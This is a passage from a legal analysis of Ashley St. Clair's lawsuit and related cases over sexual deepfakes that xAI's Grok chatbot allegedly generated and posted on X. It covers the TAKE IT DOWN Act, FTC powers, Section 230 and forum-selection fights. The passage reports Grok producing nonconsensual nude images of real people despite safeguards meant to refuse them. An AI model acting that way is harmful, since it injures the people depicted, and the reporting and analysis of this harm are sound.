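If one of the January pictures was still on X after 19 May, St. Clair could request its removal then, and she still could now, because the removal duty applies regardless of when an image was posted.

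The removal duty concerns what a platform does after it receives a request, so X would face a penalty for leaving the picture up in May, not for letting it appear in January. That distinction would matter if X objected that this applies a new law to an old publication. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume a new law does not attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly intended it to.

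She would have to file again, even for a picture that X had already reviewed and left up, because she sent her January reports before the process existed. If Grok posted a fake nude on 5 January and X received a valid removal request at noon on 20 May, X would have until noon on 22 May to remove it. The 135 days it had already been online would not count towards any violation.

It is unclear whether any of the pictures stayed online that long. If none did, the removal duty could help her only with reposted copies and new fakes.

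### The crime of publishing a digital forgery

The Act's criminal part had been in force since 19 May 2025, so it applied to everything St. Clair describes. To convict someone over a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the person used an online service to knowingly publish a digital forgery of an identifiable individual. They must also prove four other things:

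- the individual did not consent to its publication
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm, including psychological, financial or reputational harm

Lack of consent should be the easiest element to prove. The U.S. Congress defined consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", so a woman does not consent to a fake nude by posting an ordinary photo or by failing to object. St. Clair objected publicly under some of the posts. She also had not exposed the body shown in the pictures, since Grok allegedly generated it.

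A defendant would have a stronger argument about public concern. The Congressional Research Service thinks the phrase comes from First Amendment law, where it covers anything that fairly relates to a political, social or other concern of the community, or that is of legitimate news interest. St. Clair comments on politics and has a child with Elon Musk, so people have a legitimate interest in much of what she does. But the test applies to what the picture depicts, and a fake nude depicts something she never did.

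Prosecutors can meet the harm requirement by showing either that the user intended harm or that the forgery caused it. A user who thought the picture was a joke could still be guilty if it caused the woman depicted psychological harm, and a user who meant to humiliate her could be guilty even if she never saw it. This makes the offence easier to prove than one that always requires malice, but the user must still have published the forgery knowingly.

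The picture of St. Clair and her friends in bikinis probably falls outside both the offence and the removal duty because it isn't an intimate visual depiction.

The maximum sentence for publishing a forgery of an adult is two years in prison, a fine or both. Threatening to publish one, for example to intimidate or extort someone, carries up to 18 months. After a conviction for publication, the court must also order the offender to forfeit the material, any proceeds and any personal property used to commit the crime, and to pay restitution. Restitution follows the rules for federal stalking cases, which cover the victim's full losses, including therapy and lost income. Restitution is the most direct way the Act could bring St. Clair money, but prosecutors would first have to convict someone.

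### Who "knowingly publishes" a picture that Grok posts

Congress did not define "knowingly" or "publish". The Congressional Research Service expects courts to start from the ordinary meaning of "publish", which is to make something generally known. Under that meaning, sending a picture to one person in a direct message might not count as publishing it. But at least one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing in a case about another section of the Communications Act, though an appeals court affirmed the result on different grounds. If a judge found "publish" truly ambiguous, the rule of lenity would favour the defendant.

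That doubt matters most for pictures that stay inside the Grok app. Grok's replies on X were public, so somebody clearly published them, but it is harder to say whether the user or the company did.

A user's defence that he only typed a request and Grok's account published the picture looks weak, because he made the request in a public thread where he could expect a public reply. Even if he did not publish the picture himself, a general federal statute (18 U.S.C. 2) treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as though he had committed it directly.

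Whether a user knew that Grok would post an intimate image depends on what he asked for. A user who asked Grok to show St. Clair naked knew roughly what it would post. One who asked for a bikini and got a picture with a visible nipple might not have known, and prosecutors would struggle to convict him on the request alone.

For xAI, knowledge would be harder to prove than publication. Its software, Grok, posted the pictures from its own account, which looks a lot like publishing, and a "person" under the Communications Act can be a corporation. But Grok posts automatically, and no employee has to see a picture first. Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, so prosecutors would need to find employees who knew enough.

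In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), an identity-theft case, the Supreme Court read "knowingly" as applying to the later elements of the offence as well as to the verb. By the same reasoning, xAI would have to know that it was publishing a forgery of an identifiable person, and it probably wouldn't be enough for staff to know that Grok was undressing people in general.

St. Clair's complaints could give xAI some of that knowledge, but only after Grok had posted the pictures she complained about. Prosecutors might argue that a company continues to publish a picture until it takes the picture down. That argument is weak, because Congress addressed leaving pictures up in a separate part of the Act, with its own penalty.

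Prosecutors would have a stronger case over pictures that Grok posted after employees knew it was repeatedly making fake nudes of St. Clair. Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court described this as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. xAI would reply that it was trying to fix the problem, and could point to the restrictions of 14 January. Even gross carelessness would not be enough to convict it.

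A company can't go to prison, but general federal sentencing law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for an offence of this grade, or twice the gain or loss if that is higher. Section 230 would be no defence, because it does not limit federal criminal law. The Act extends an older defence in the Communications Act to the new offences. That defence protects someone who only provides access to a network they do not control, and it does not cover creating the content, so it fits a broadband provider much better than it fits xAI.

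Senator Ron Wyden told Axios in January that companies should be "held fully responsible" for what their chatbots generate, and that states must act if the Justice Department would not. That policy is easy to defend, but the users who asked for the pictures are much easier to prosecute under this offence than the company is.

### The prosecutions so far

Federal prosecutors have used the Act's criminal provisions mainly against people who posted fakes themselves. James Strahler II, whose guilty plea produced the first conviction, had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he sent at least six women harassing messages that included real and AI-made nude images of them. One of the charges against him was publishing a digital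 forgery of an adult, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* (2026). The same offence would apply to a fake nude of St. Clair.

In September 2026 a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. His sentence is a poor guide to what someone who prompted Grok might face, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the forgery count could account for at most two of the 15 years.

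Two cases from May 2026 concern the forgery offence more directly. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes separate charges against Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. Prosecutors allege that Shannon posted at least 360 albums of fakes showing about 90 women, and that the albums received millions of views. They accuse Hernandez of posting about 113 albums showing around 50 women, including some who were not public figures. Both men were presumed innocent when the department announced the charges.

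The alleged victims included actresses, singers and political figures, so prosecutors evidently did not think that fame makes a fake nude a matter of public concern. That view is relevant to St. Clair, but no judge had accepted it in those cases when the department announced them.

In June 2026 the authorities also seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which held hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes, many of them of famous women. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, a judge found probable cause that people were using the domains to violate the Act. The seizure shows that the criminal part can be used to disrupt a service as well as to punish an individual. But probable cause is a much lower standard than proof of guilt, and people used those domains to publish sexual fakes on a huge scale, while X and Grok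 have many other uses.

Prosecutors can sometimes charge cyberstalking instead of the new offence. A grand jury indicted Anthony Belford in June 2026 for cyberstalking alone, although he allegedly posted AI-made nudes of a woman repeatedly, according to the Justice Department's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge* (2026). Cyberstalking generally carries up to five years, more than twice the new offence's maximum for a forgery of an adult. But it requires a course of conduct, so it would not cover a stranger who asked Grok for one picture.

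The FBI has already obtained evidence from Grok against at least one user. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a search warrant for the prompts that Simon Tuck allegedly used to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. In St. Clair's case, many of the prompts were public posts, so investigators would mostly need to identify who controlled the accounts.

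Techdirt reported in July that police had arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them. It also reported that xAI had sued a user over such material. These actions fit the company's position that users are to blame. The Strahler, Shannon and Hernandez cases do not test that position, because each man posted, or allegedly posted, the fakes himself. In a case about a picture that Grok's account published, a court would have to decide who the publisher was.

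### The FTC's powers over platforms

The Act treats a platform's failure to "reasonably comply" with the removal requirements, including the deadline, as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, not as a crime. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company has broken a rule or an earlier order, but under the Act it can seek a penalty for the first violation.

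The FTC cites section 5(m)(1)(A) of the FTC Act as its authority for those penalties. Their possible size depends on how a court counts violations. Under that section, a violator must have actual knowledge that the rule prohibits the conduct, or a court must be able to fairly infer that knowledge from the circumstances. X would find it very hard to plead ignorance after the FTC's chairman wrote to remind it of the duty. Before suing for a penalty, the FTC must normally offer the case to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to take it.

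The FTC can also ask a court to order a platform to change its practices. For rule violations, the FTC Act lets the agency seek damages for people who were harmed. St. Clair could in theory receive money from an FTC case about a future failure to remove content, but she could not start or control that case.

The word "reasonably" probably gives platforms some room for isolated mistakes. If X removed 9,990 of 10,000 images on time, it could argue that it had reasonably complied. The FTC is therefore more likely to build a case on a pattern of ignored requests than on one person's complaint, however well documented.

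### Why the person shown cannot sue under the Act

Congress made the FTC the enforcer of the removal duty and did not give the people shown in the images a right to sue platforms that violate it. Courts rarely infer such a right. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a private person can sue to enforce a federal statute only if Congress intended to allow it. Here the evidence suggests it did not, since Congress took the Act's definition of an intimate image from a law that lets individuals sue but did not copy that provision.

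Leaving enforcement to one agency is defensible. The duty applies to small forums as well as to Meta and X, and a volunteer-run forum might not survive a single lawsuit. The threat of thousands of private claims would also give platforms another reason to delete lawful images. An agency can overlook honest mistakes and concentrate on platforms that ignore requests.

But it also means a person whose picture stays up can't make anyone act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If St. Clair sent the FTC a perfect complaint and it did nothing, she would have almost no way to challenge that.

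This is why the FTC's independence matters. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that President Trump had fired the agency's two Democratic commissioners, and quoted an expert who questioned how committed the administration would be to enforcing these laws against X and Musk. State attorneys general are less exposed to pressure from the administration, but the Act doesn't authorise them to enforce the removal duty, so they have to rely on other laws.

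### The civil claim from 2022

The law that supplied the Act's definition of an intimate image, 15 U.S.C. 6851, has been in force since October 2022. It lets the person shown sue whoever disclosed such an image without her consent. The defendant must have known she did not consent or recklessly disregarded whether she did. She can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, and the court can order the defendant to stop displaying the image.

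The 2022 law's civil claim would be useful to St. Clair if it covers deepfakes, a question the Congressional Research Service called unsettled in May 2025. Congress did not amend that law when it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so a court could conclude that Congress meant the claim only for people whose real images were disclosed.

A plaintiff could answer that the Act treats a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, but that argument is weaker here than it is for the removal duty. Congress wrote the removal duty and the definition of a forgery together in 2025, so it makes sense to use one to interpret the other, but their wording is weaker evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2022. A plaintiff can still make the argument in good faith, but relying on this claim alone would be risky.

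### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would remove the doubt by expressly adding deepfakes to the 2022 law. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks the positions of members of Congress, the person shown could sue anyone who, without her consent, knowingly made the fake, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. As in the 2022 law, the defendant would be liable only if they knew that she did not consent or recklessly ignored the possibility.

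The words "requested and received" would make it much easier to bring claims against Grok users, because a court would not have to decide whether a user "published" a picture if the user had asked for it and received it. The bill would also cover fakes labeled as fake, so it would matter less that everyone reading a Grok thread knew the picture was artificial. A claim against xAI for making the picture would still raise the question of what the company knew.

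Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A plaintiff could instead recover her actual losses and the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue from the time she discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026. The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* records that it is "held at the desk" in the House, meaning it has not gone to a committee. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported on 17 November that the bill had stalled. Hilton, who says there are more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online, had returned to Washington to press for a vote.

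Similar legislation passed the Senate in 2024 and also stalled in the House, according to CyberScoop. Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before it adjourns in December. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters would need a new bill.

Even if the House passed the bill in time, it might not help St. Clair with the January pictures. Under *Landgraf*, a court would presume that new liability does not apply to earlier conduct unless Congress made clear that it does, and a long time limit for suing is not enough by itself. Someone who shared one of the old fakes after the bill became law would be more exposed to liability.

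| Law | In force in January 2026? | Who can bring a case | Does it cover sexual deepfakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal duty | No | FTC | Probably |
| Digital forgery offence | Yes | Federal prosecutors | Yes, expressly |
| 15 U.S.C. 6851 | Yes | The person shown | Unsettled |
| DEFIANCE Act | No, still a bill | The person shown | Yes, if it becomes law |

### What the FTC has done since May

Groups were asking the authorities to act against Grok well before the removal duty took effect. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), dated 5 January, repeated a request the group and its allies had first made the previous August. Two days later, NCOSE asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate X. The FTC could already have opened an inquiry under its general powers. For example, if X promised zero tolerance for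 non-consensual nudity but routinely left it up, the agency could have examined whether the promise was deceptive.

House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) also sent Musk questions about Grok, with answers due by 5 March. They were in the minority and could not force him to reply.

The FTC's work on the Act itself has mostly been warnings and advice. After writing to X and 14 other companies in May, it opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov on the day the duty took effect. The FTC accepts complaints there that a platform failed to act on a valid request or has no process for making one. It sent the letters to 12 "nudify" services a day later, and they remain its most pointed public step under the Act.

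In September the FTC published an alert on how to report a platform and more advice for people whose images are online. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) reprinted the advice. The FTC also posted a video message about the law from Chairman Andrew Ferguson on its consumer website. It scheduled an event for librarians, FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), for December.

Neither the May announcement nor the September advice gives the number of complaints. A total would be useful, though it would include mistaken complaints. A count for each platform would be more revealing.

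Searches on 6 December 2026 found no FTC lawsuit or settlement under the Act and no announced FTC investigation of X or Grok. The closest case was a suit the FTC (2026) brought in October against the operator of a "sextortion relief" service. Sextortion means threatening to release someone's intimate images unless they pay or comply. The agency accuses the operator of misleading victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. The suit does not involve a platform's removal duty.

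Less than seven months without a case is too short a time to support firm conclusions. The FTC normally investigates in private and often takes more than a year to sue, so it could be investigating X without the public knowing. X may also be removing what it has to. But the lack of a case is also what we would expect if critics were right that the agency would go easy on Musk's companies, and no public evidence so far distinguishes between these explanations.

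X Corp. has asked the FTC to end a 2022 order imposed on the company for earlier violations of the FTC Act. In a letter of 22 July, Senator Ed Markey urged the agency to refuse, and described X as claiming that changing its name from Twitter freed it from the privacy obligations it had inherited (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The order is separate from the removal duty, but the FTC's answer to the petition would be better evidence of how it treats X than a reminder it sent to 15 companies at once.

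## How the alleged failure to remove works in her lawsuit

St. Clair cannot enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty herself, so her lawsuit relies on other law. The claims reporters have identified come from state law on unsafe products, careless or outrageous conduct, and unfair gain, and none depends on the Act's 48-hour deadline. The alleged failure to remove the images matters mainly as evidence of what xAI knew and what it did next.

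### Her claims and the orders she wants

St. Clair brought nine claims in her original complaint, and news reports identify seven. The Independent lists design defect, manufacturing defect, negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) adds marketing defect and unjust enrichment, and The Verge adds public nuisance. The amended complaint from her lawyers at C.A. Goldberg may have changed that list.

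No report mentions a claim under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Her lawyers could still cite the Act as background, but the published quotations from the complaint do not mention it.

Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law, which lets people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, is a closer fit. The publisher must have known, or had reason to know, that the person did not consent, and a removal request would be direct evidence of that knowledge. But the section covers parts of an "audiovisual work", so xAI could argue that it excludes still pictures. It's unclear whether one of her two other claims is under this section.

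She wants a jury trial, compensation, punitive damages, interest and costs. On every claim, she also wants an injunction, which is a court order telling xAI what it must do or stop doing. She first asked for a restraining order to prevent xAI from making more deepfakes of her. A federal judge in New York denied that order and a preliminary injunction in January, but told xAI to explain why he should not grant relief, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026).

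The Verge describes the emergency request as concerning new images. It is unclear from public accounts whether she also asked for an order to delete existing posts, which would be a separate remedy.

### What her removal requests would prove

The table uses New York law, because she sued there.

| Claim | What she must show | What her requests add |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Grok was not reasonably safe, and its design caused her harm | A little, mostly about later images |
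| Manufacturing defect | Grok did not work as xAI intended | Very little |
| Marketing defect | xAI failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about | Knowledge of the danger |
| Negligence | xAI owed her reasonable care and did not take it | Knowledge, and foreseeable further harm |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct, with intent to cause severe distress or disregard of that risk | Lack of consent, and knowledge of her distress |
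| Public nuisance | Harm to the public, and a special injury to her | Some evidence of her own injury |
| Unjust enrichment | xAI unfairly kept a benefit at her expense | Evidence that it kept the benefit after she objected |

Her removal requests can prove xAI's knowledge only from the time it received them. They do not help her with the first bikini picture, which Grok had already posted when she objected, but they could help a great deal with pictures Grok made afterwards. A jury might therefore have to separate the harm she suffered before her first objection from the harm that followed, and X's records of when people viewed each post would help it do so.

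The requests fit most naturally into her negligence claim. xAI's best answer is that it owed her no duty to control strangers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty of care in how they marketed their guns. But a gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, while xAI was still running Grok when each new picture appeared. If xAI's staff knew that Grok kept generating undressed pictures of St. Clair and that she had objected, they could easily have foreseen further harm to her.

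The requests also matter to the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because a company's conduct looks worse if it continues after being asked to stop. This claim is hard to win in New York, though. In *Howell v. New York Post* (1993), the state's highest court observed that every such claim it had considered had failed because the conduct was not outrageous enough.

St. Clair's public profile also makes her case harder. The Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) that a public figure cannot recover for distress over a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. xAI could argue that anyone reading the thread would know the picture was fake. That argument is fair for the swastika picture but weaker for a realistic nude that can circulate without the thread.

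According to Baldocchi, New York juries decide design defect claims by weighing a product's usefulness against its risks. Courts normally judge the product as it was when it left the seller's hands, so later complaints provide little evidence about the original design. Grok is unusual because xAI can change it at any time, so St. Clair could argue that the relevant product is the version running when each picture appeared, including versions that ran after she complained. She could also argue, as Jane Doe does in California, that a chatbot able to post pictures of people should have had a way to delete them at those people's request.

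X's restrictions of 14 January suggest that a safer design was possible. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars using later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix problems. But if the company disputes that a precaution was feasible, a judge can admit the later measures to show that it was.

The manufacturing claim looks like the weakest, since Grok apparently did what users asked. But xAI has given the claim some support by saying it designed its safeguards to refuse explicit images of real people. If so, a fake nude of St. Clair departed from the intended design.

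Ignored requests from many people would support the public nuisance claim better than hers alone. To prove unjust enrichment, she would have to show that xAI benefited from the images of her, such as through subscriptions or advertising. New York courts often dismiss unjust enrichment claims that merely repeat another claim.

### Punitive damages

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish the defendant. To get them, St. Clair would need to show something like conscious disregard of her rights, and proving that xAI ignored her requests is one of the more obvious ways to do that. Her lawyers allege in the complaint, as MLex quotes it, that xAI chose to "willfully turn a blind eye and even celebrate" sexual exploitation.

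In *Loughry v. Lincoln First Bank* (1986), New York's highest court held that an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if a "superior officer" ordered, took part in or approved it. Neither an apology generated by Grok nor a mistake by a junior reviewer would meet that test. The difficulty for St. Clair is that she would need messages showing that managers knew of her complaints, or knew that the company was ignoring complaints like hers, and let it continue. Her lawyers' notice before the lawsuit is more likely than her posts to have reached managers, but it came after most of the events she describes.

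### Whether a future legal duty can show what was reasonable

New York courts can treat violating a statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. That rule does not help St. Clair with the removal duty, because X could not have violated that duty in January.

She could make a more modest argument that the Act helps to show what a careful company would have done. Congress had already decided that 48 hours was a workable limit for platforms of every size, and X had known this since May 2025. Meta's statement that it complied several months early, if accurate, suggests that large platforms could meet the limit. A precaution can also be reasonable before the law requires it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court in New York held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although no statute required radios and few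 tugs had them.

xAI has a good reply. Congress deliberately gave platforms a year, presumably because it thought they needed time to build a process. If a jury could treat the 48-hour limit as binding in January, it would take away time that Congress had granted. The delay is a weaker excuse in this case, however, because by St. Clair's account X had already reviewed her reports and did not need a new process to make a different decision.

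A judge might reasonably let a jury hear about the Act as evidence of what was feasible, with an instruction that it was not yet in force. Other judges would exclude it because jurors could easily confuse what was feasible with what the law required.

The state attorneys general who urged xAI to honour removal requests also asked how it would eliminate the images Grok had already made, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. Their letter of 23 January is good evidence of what xAI knew from then on, but not of what it knew when St. Clair first complained, because it came eight days after she sued.

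X's own ban on non-consensual nudity was in force and may be more useful to St. Clair than the Act. But in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Otherwise companies would have a reason to write weaker rules.

### Section 230 and the images Grok made

Section 230 could defeat many of these claims before a jury hears them. It applies if three things are true:

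- the defendant provides an interactive computer service
- the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information
- somebody else provided that information

X clearly provides such a service. Grok probably does too, because many people use it through xAI's servers.

She accuses xAI of building a dangerous product, partly so that her product claims will not be treated as complaints about publishing. Courts have sometimes accepted this distinction between product design and publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court in California let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. Their claim concerned the filter and did not depend on anyone posting a picture.

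St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, has also lost with this approach. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), she represented a man whose former boyfriend had used fake profiles on a dating app to send strangers to Herrick's home. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times. He argued that the app was defective and that Grindr had ignored the complaints, but the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of his product claims, largely because the harm came from what another user had posted.

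St. Clair's case differs mainly in who made the material. The former boyfriend wrote the Grindr profiles, while she argues that xAI itself created Grok's pictures. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* drew the same distinction about an earlier selfie that Grok had edited and posted.

xAI can answer that users chose the photo and wrote the request, and that Grok only carried it out. Its own suit against a Grok user takes the same line and relies largely on its terms of service, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. For some of St. Clair's pictures the argument has force, since a user who asks for a bikini made of floss has supplied the degrading idea.

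But a user's contribution alone does not give xAI the protection. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, so a picture can have more than one provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the California-based appeals court gave the example of an editor who removes "not" from a user's message that somebody did not steal an artwork. The editor is responsible for the libel because the edit made a harmless message libelous. Grok allegedly did something similar when it generated a naked body from a photo of a clothed woman.

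St. Clair has the better argument on this point. But the Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated material, and a judge could see Grok as a powerful editing tool under the user's control.

### Section 230 and the images that stayed up

A claim about leaving an image online is closer to what Section 230 was written to prevent. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran asked AOL to remove them and sued over its delay. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after he had reported the posts. The judges reasoned that if a complaint alone created liability, services would delete whatever people complained about.

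This would be a serious obstacle if St. Clair sued over pictures that users had copied and reposted. The email in which X found no violation would not change the result, because deciding whether to remove a user's post is a normal part of publishing. But if xAI created the original pictures on Grok's account, nobody else provided them, and xAI cannot rely on Section 230 simply because the claim concerns the week after it posted them.

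| Conduct | Likely strength of a Section 230 defence |
|---|---|
| xAI's software makes and posts the picture | Weak |
| xAI leaves its own chatbot's post up | Weak, if xAI created the picture |
| X Corp. leaves Grok's post up | Stronger, if a court treats xAI as a separate provider |
| X Corp. leaves up a user's copy | Strong |

The separation between the companies could therefore help them, because X Corp. might argue that Grok's pictures came from "another" provider, its sister company. A court might reject this argument if the two companies ran Grok's account together, but it still gives St. Clair a reason to focus on xAI and on the making of the pictures.

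St. Clair might also be able to base a claim on Grok's promise to stop. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles that her former boyfriend had made with nude photos of her. A Yahoo director promised to take the matter to the right department personally, but nothing happened for about two months. The appeals court held that Section 230 blocked the claim that Yahoo had carelessly failed to remove the profiles, but not a claim based on the broken promise. A promise claim would be harder for St. Clair because a chatbot made the promise and she does not seem to have relied on it for long. Reporters do not list it among her claims.

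### Could Section 230 block the FTC?

X could also invoke the same shield against the removal duty itself. If the FTC sought a penalty because X left up a user's picture, X could argue that the agency was treating it as the publisher of someone else's material.

Congress did not exempt the removal duty from Section 230. The existing exceptions cover federal criminal law and section 223 of the Communications Act, which contains the TAKE IT DOWN Act's new crimes. But the removal duty is in section 223a, and the FTC enforces it in civil cases. Companies can also raise Section 230 as a defence against the FTC. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court considered the defence on its merits and rejected it because the company had helped to develop the deceptive material.

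The argument would probably still fail. The removal duty applies mainly to forums for user-generated content, so a shield for that content would leave the duty with almost no effect. Courts try to avoid reading one statute in a way that makes another meaningless, and they often let a later, more specific law prevail over an earlier, general one. A platform could respond that Congress could have written an exception and chose not to. No court appears to have decided the question. For pictures that Grok made and posted, the FTC could also use St. Clair's argument that they are the company's own content.

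### The two cases in New York and Texas

The courts have so far spent more time on where St. Clair can sue than on the merits of her claims. xAI says its terms of service require her case to be heard in Texas under a forum-selection clause, a contract term that fixes which courts must hear disputes between the parties.

On 15 January, the day St. Clair sued, xAI moved her case to the federal court in Manhattan. Law360 lists it as number 1:26-cv-00386, before Judge Andrew L. Carter Jr. The same day, xAI sued her in the Northern District of Texas, alleging that she breached a contract by filing the New York lawsuit. xAI is seeking an undisclosed sum, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal, which quotes Goldberg as saying she had never seen a defendant make such a move.

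Five days later, Mealey's reported that the New York judge had asked why the case should not go to Texas. On 23 June the court enforced the clause against St. Clair, according to PPC Land. She had conceded seeing the terms, so she could not make the argument that later worked for a user in California.

She then asked the federal appeals court in New York for a writ of mandamus, an order that appeals courts grant only in exceptional cases to correct a lower court. She asked the trial judge to pause the transfer until the appeals court had decided. Mealey's reported that he had refused by 8 July because she had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed. Public reports up to early December do not record a decision on the petition.

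The Texas case, number 7:26-cv-00005, is before Judge Reed O'Connor. In her April motion to dismiss it, St. Clair accused xAI of using the clause as a weapon to get ahead of her own case, according to Law360. In its August reply, xAI argued that she broke the terms by suing in New York, Law360 reported. There is no public report of a ruling on her motion since then.

The New York order helps xAI in Texas because a federal judge has already held St. Clair to the clause. But it also weakens the practical case for a separate lawsuit. If her claims are going to Texas anyway, xAI is getting the court it bargained for, and only its demand for money remains. That money might cover the cost of fighting her in New York, but xAI would still have to prove its loss.

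The choice of court could affect which state's law governs St. Clair's claims. In *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013), the Supreme Court held that judges should enforce valid forum-selection clauses in all but exceptional cases. It also held that when a case moves because of such a clause, the new court does not use the first state's rules for choosing which law applies. A Texas judge could therefore apply Texas product law instead of New York's.

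He would also follow the federal appeals court for Texas on Section 230. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), that court rejected a negligence claim by a girl who met a man through the site and said he had sexually assaulted her. It held that her complaint about missing safety measures was really a complaint about what users had published. St. Clair could argue that her case is different because MySpace had not written the messages, but the precedent is unfavorable to her.

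Critics object to the choice of this Texas court. X's headquarters are in Bastrop, which is in a different federal district. Fortune reports that the Northern District assigns cases by the division where they are filed, not at random across the district. It also reports that Judge O'Connor has owned Tesla stock while hearing cases about X. He has stepped aside at least once but has sometimes declined to. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that the companies were "doing a form of judge shopping". Musk and the company have not explained the choice. Large companies routinely choose a convenient court in their terms, and judges in several states have enforced X's clause, so the choice of court alone would rarely defeat the clause.

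### Why two Grok cases stayed in California

Two federal judges in California refused to send Grok cases to Texas after St. Clair had lost on the same question. The cases differ mostly in what each person had seen or agreed to.

| Case | Ruling in 2026 | Result | Important fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *St. Clair* | 23 June | To Texas | She conceded seeing the terms |
| *Skaggs* | 13 August | Stays in California | The notice of terms was too faint |
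| *Doe* | Late September | Stays in California | The plaintiffs disputed that they had agreed |

Austin Skaggs sued over the privacy of his conversations with Grok. xAI argued that he had accepted its terms twice, first by creating an account and then by sending messages. Judge Beth Labson Freeman examined both screens. On the sign-up page, the notice of terms was at the very bottom, below four large buttons, in grey text with white links. On the chat page, the notice was again at the bottom, far from the box where people type, and the links were not underlined.

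xAI did win part of the argument. The judge agreed that someone who opens an optional account and uses it repeatedly should expect some terms to apply. But xAI still had to show those terms clearly enough, and she found that it had not. She expressly distinguished St. Clair's case because of the concession.

*Skaggs* would have been more useful to St. Clair if she had disputed having notice of xAI's terms. xAI says she accepted them by asking Grok to delete pictures, and someone doing that has even less reason to look for terms than someone opening an account. But the California ruling came seven weeks after the ruling in her case, applied California contract law and concerned Grok's own website, so it does not show that the New York judge made a mistake on the facts before him.

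The *Doe* case resembles St. Clair's more closely because it concerns sexual deepfakes and includes claims about defects, negligence and public nuisance. xAI relied on the "Got it" button that three plaintiffs had each clicked twice, and on their continued use of X. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had changed the terms during the lawsuit. One plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms did not mention accepting future versions. A fourth plaintiff was not alleged to be an X user. She says that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X.

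Judge P. Casey Pitts also declined to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, Law360 reported. The plaintiffs may therefore get a ruling on Section 230 or on Grok's design before St. Clair does. That ruling would not bind a Texas judge, but lawyers in her case would cite it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California transferred *Trupia* to Texas, but nobody opposed the transfer, so it is weak evidence of how courts treat the clause when a party contests it.

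### How Virginia and Oregon use the failure to act

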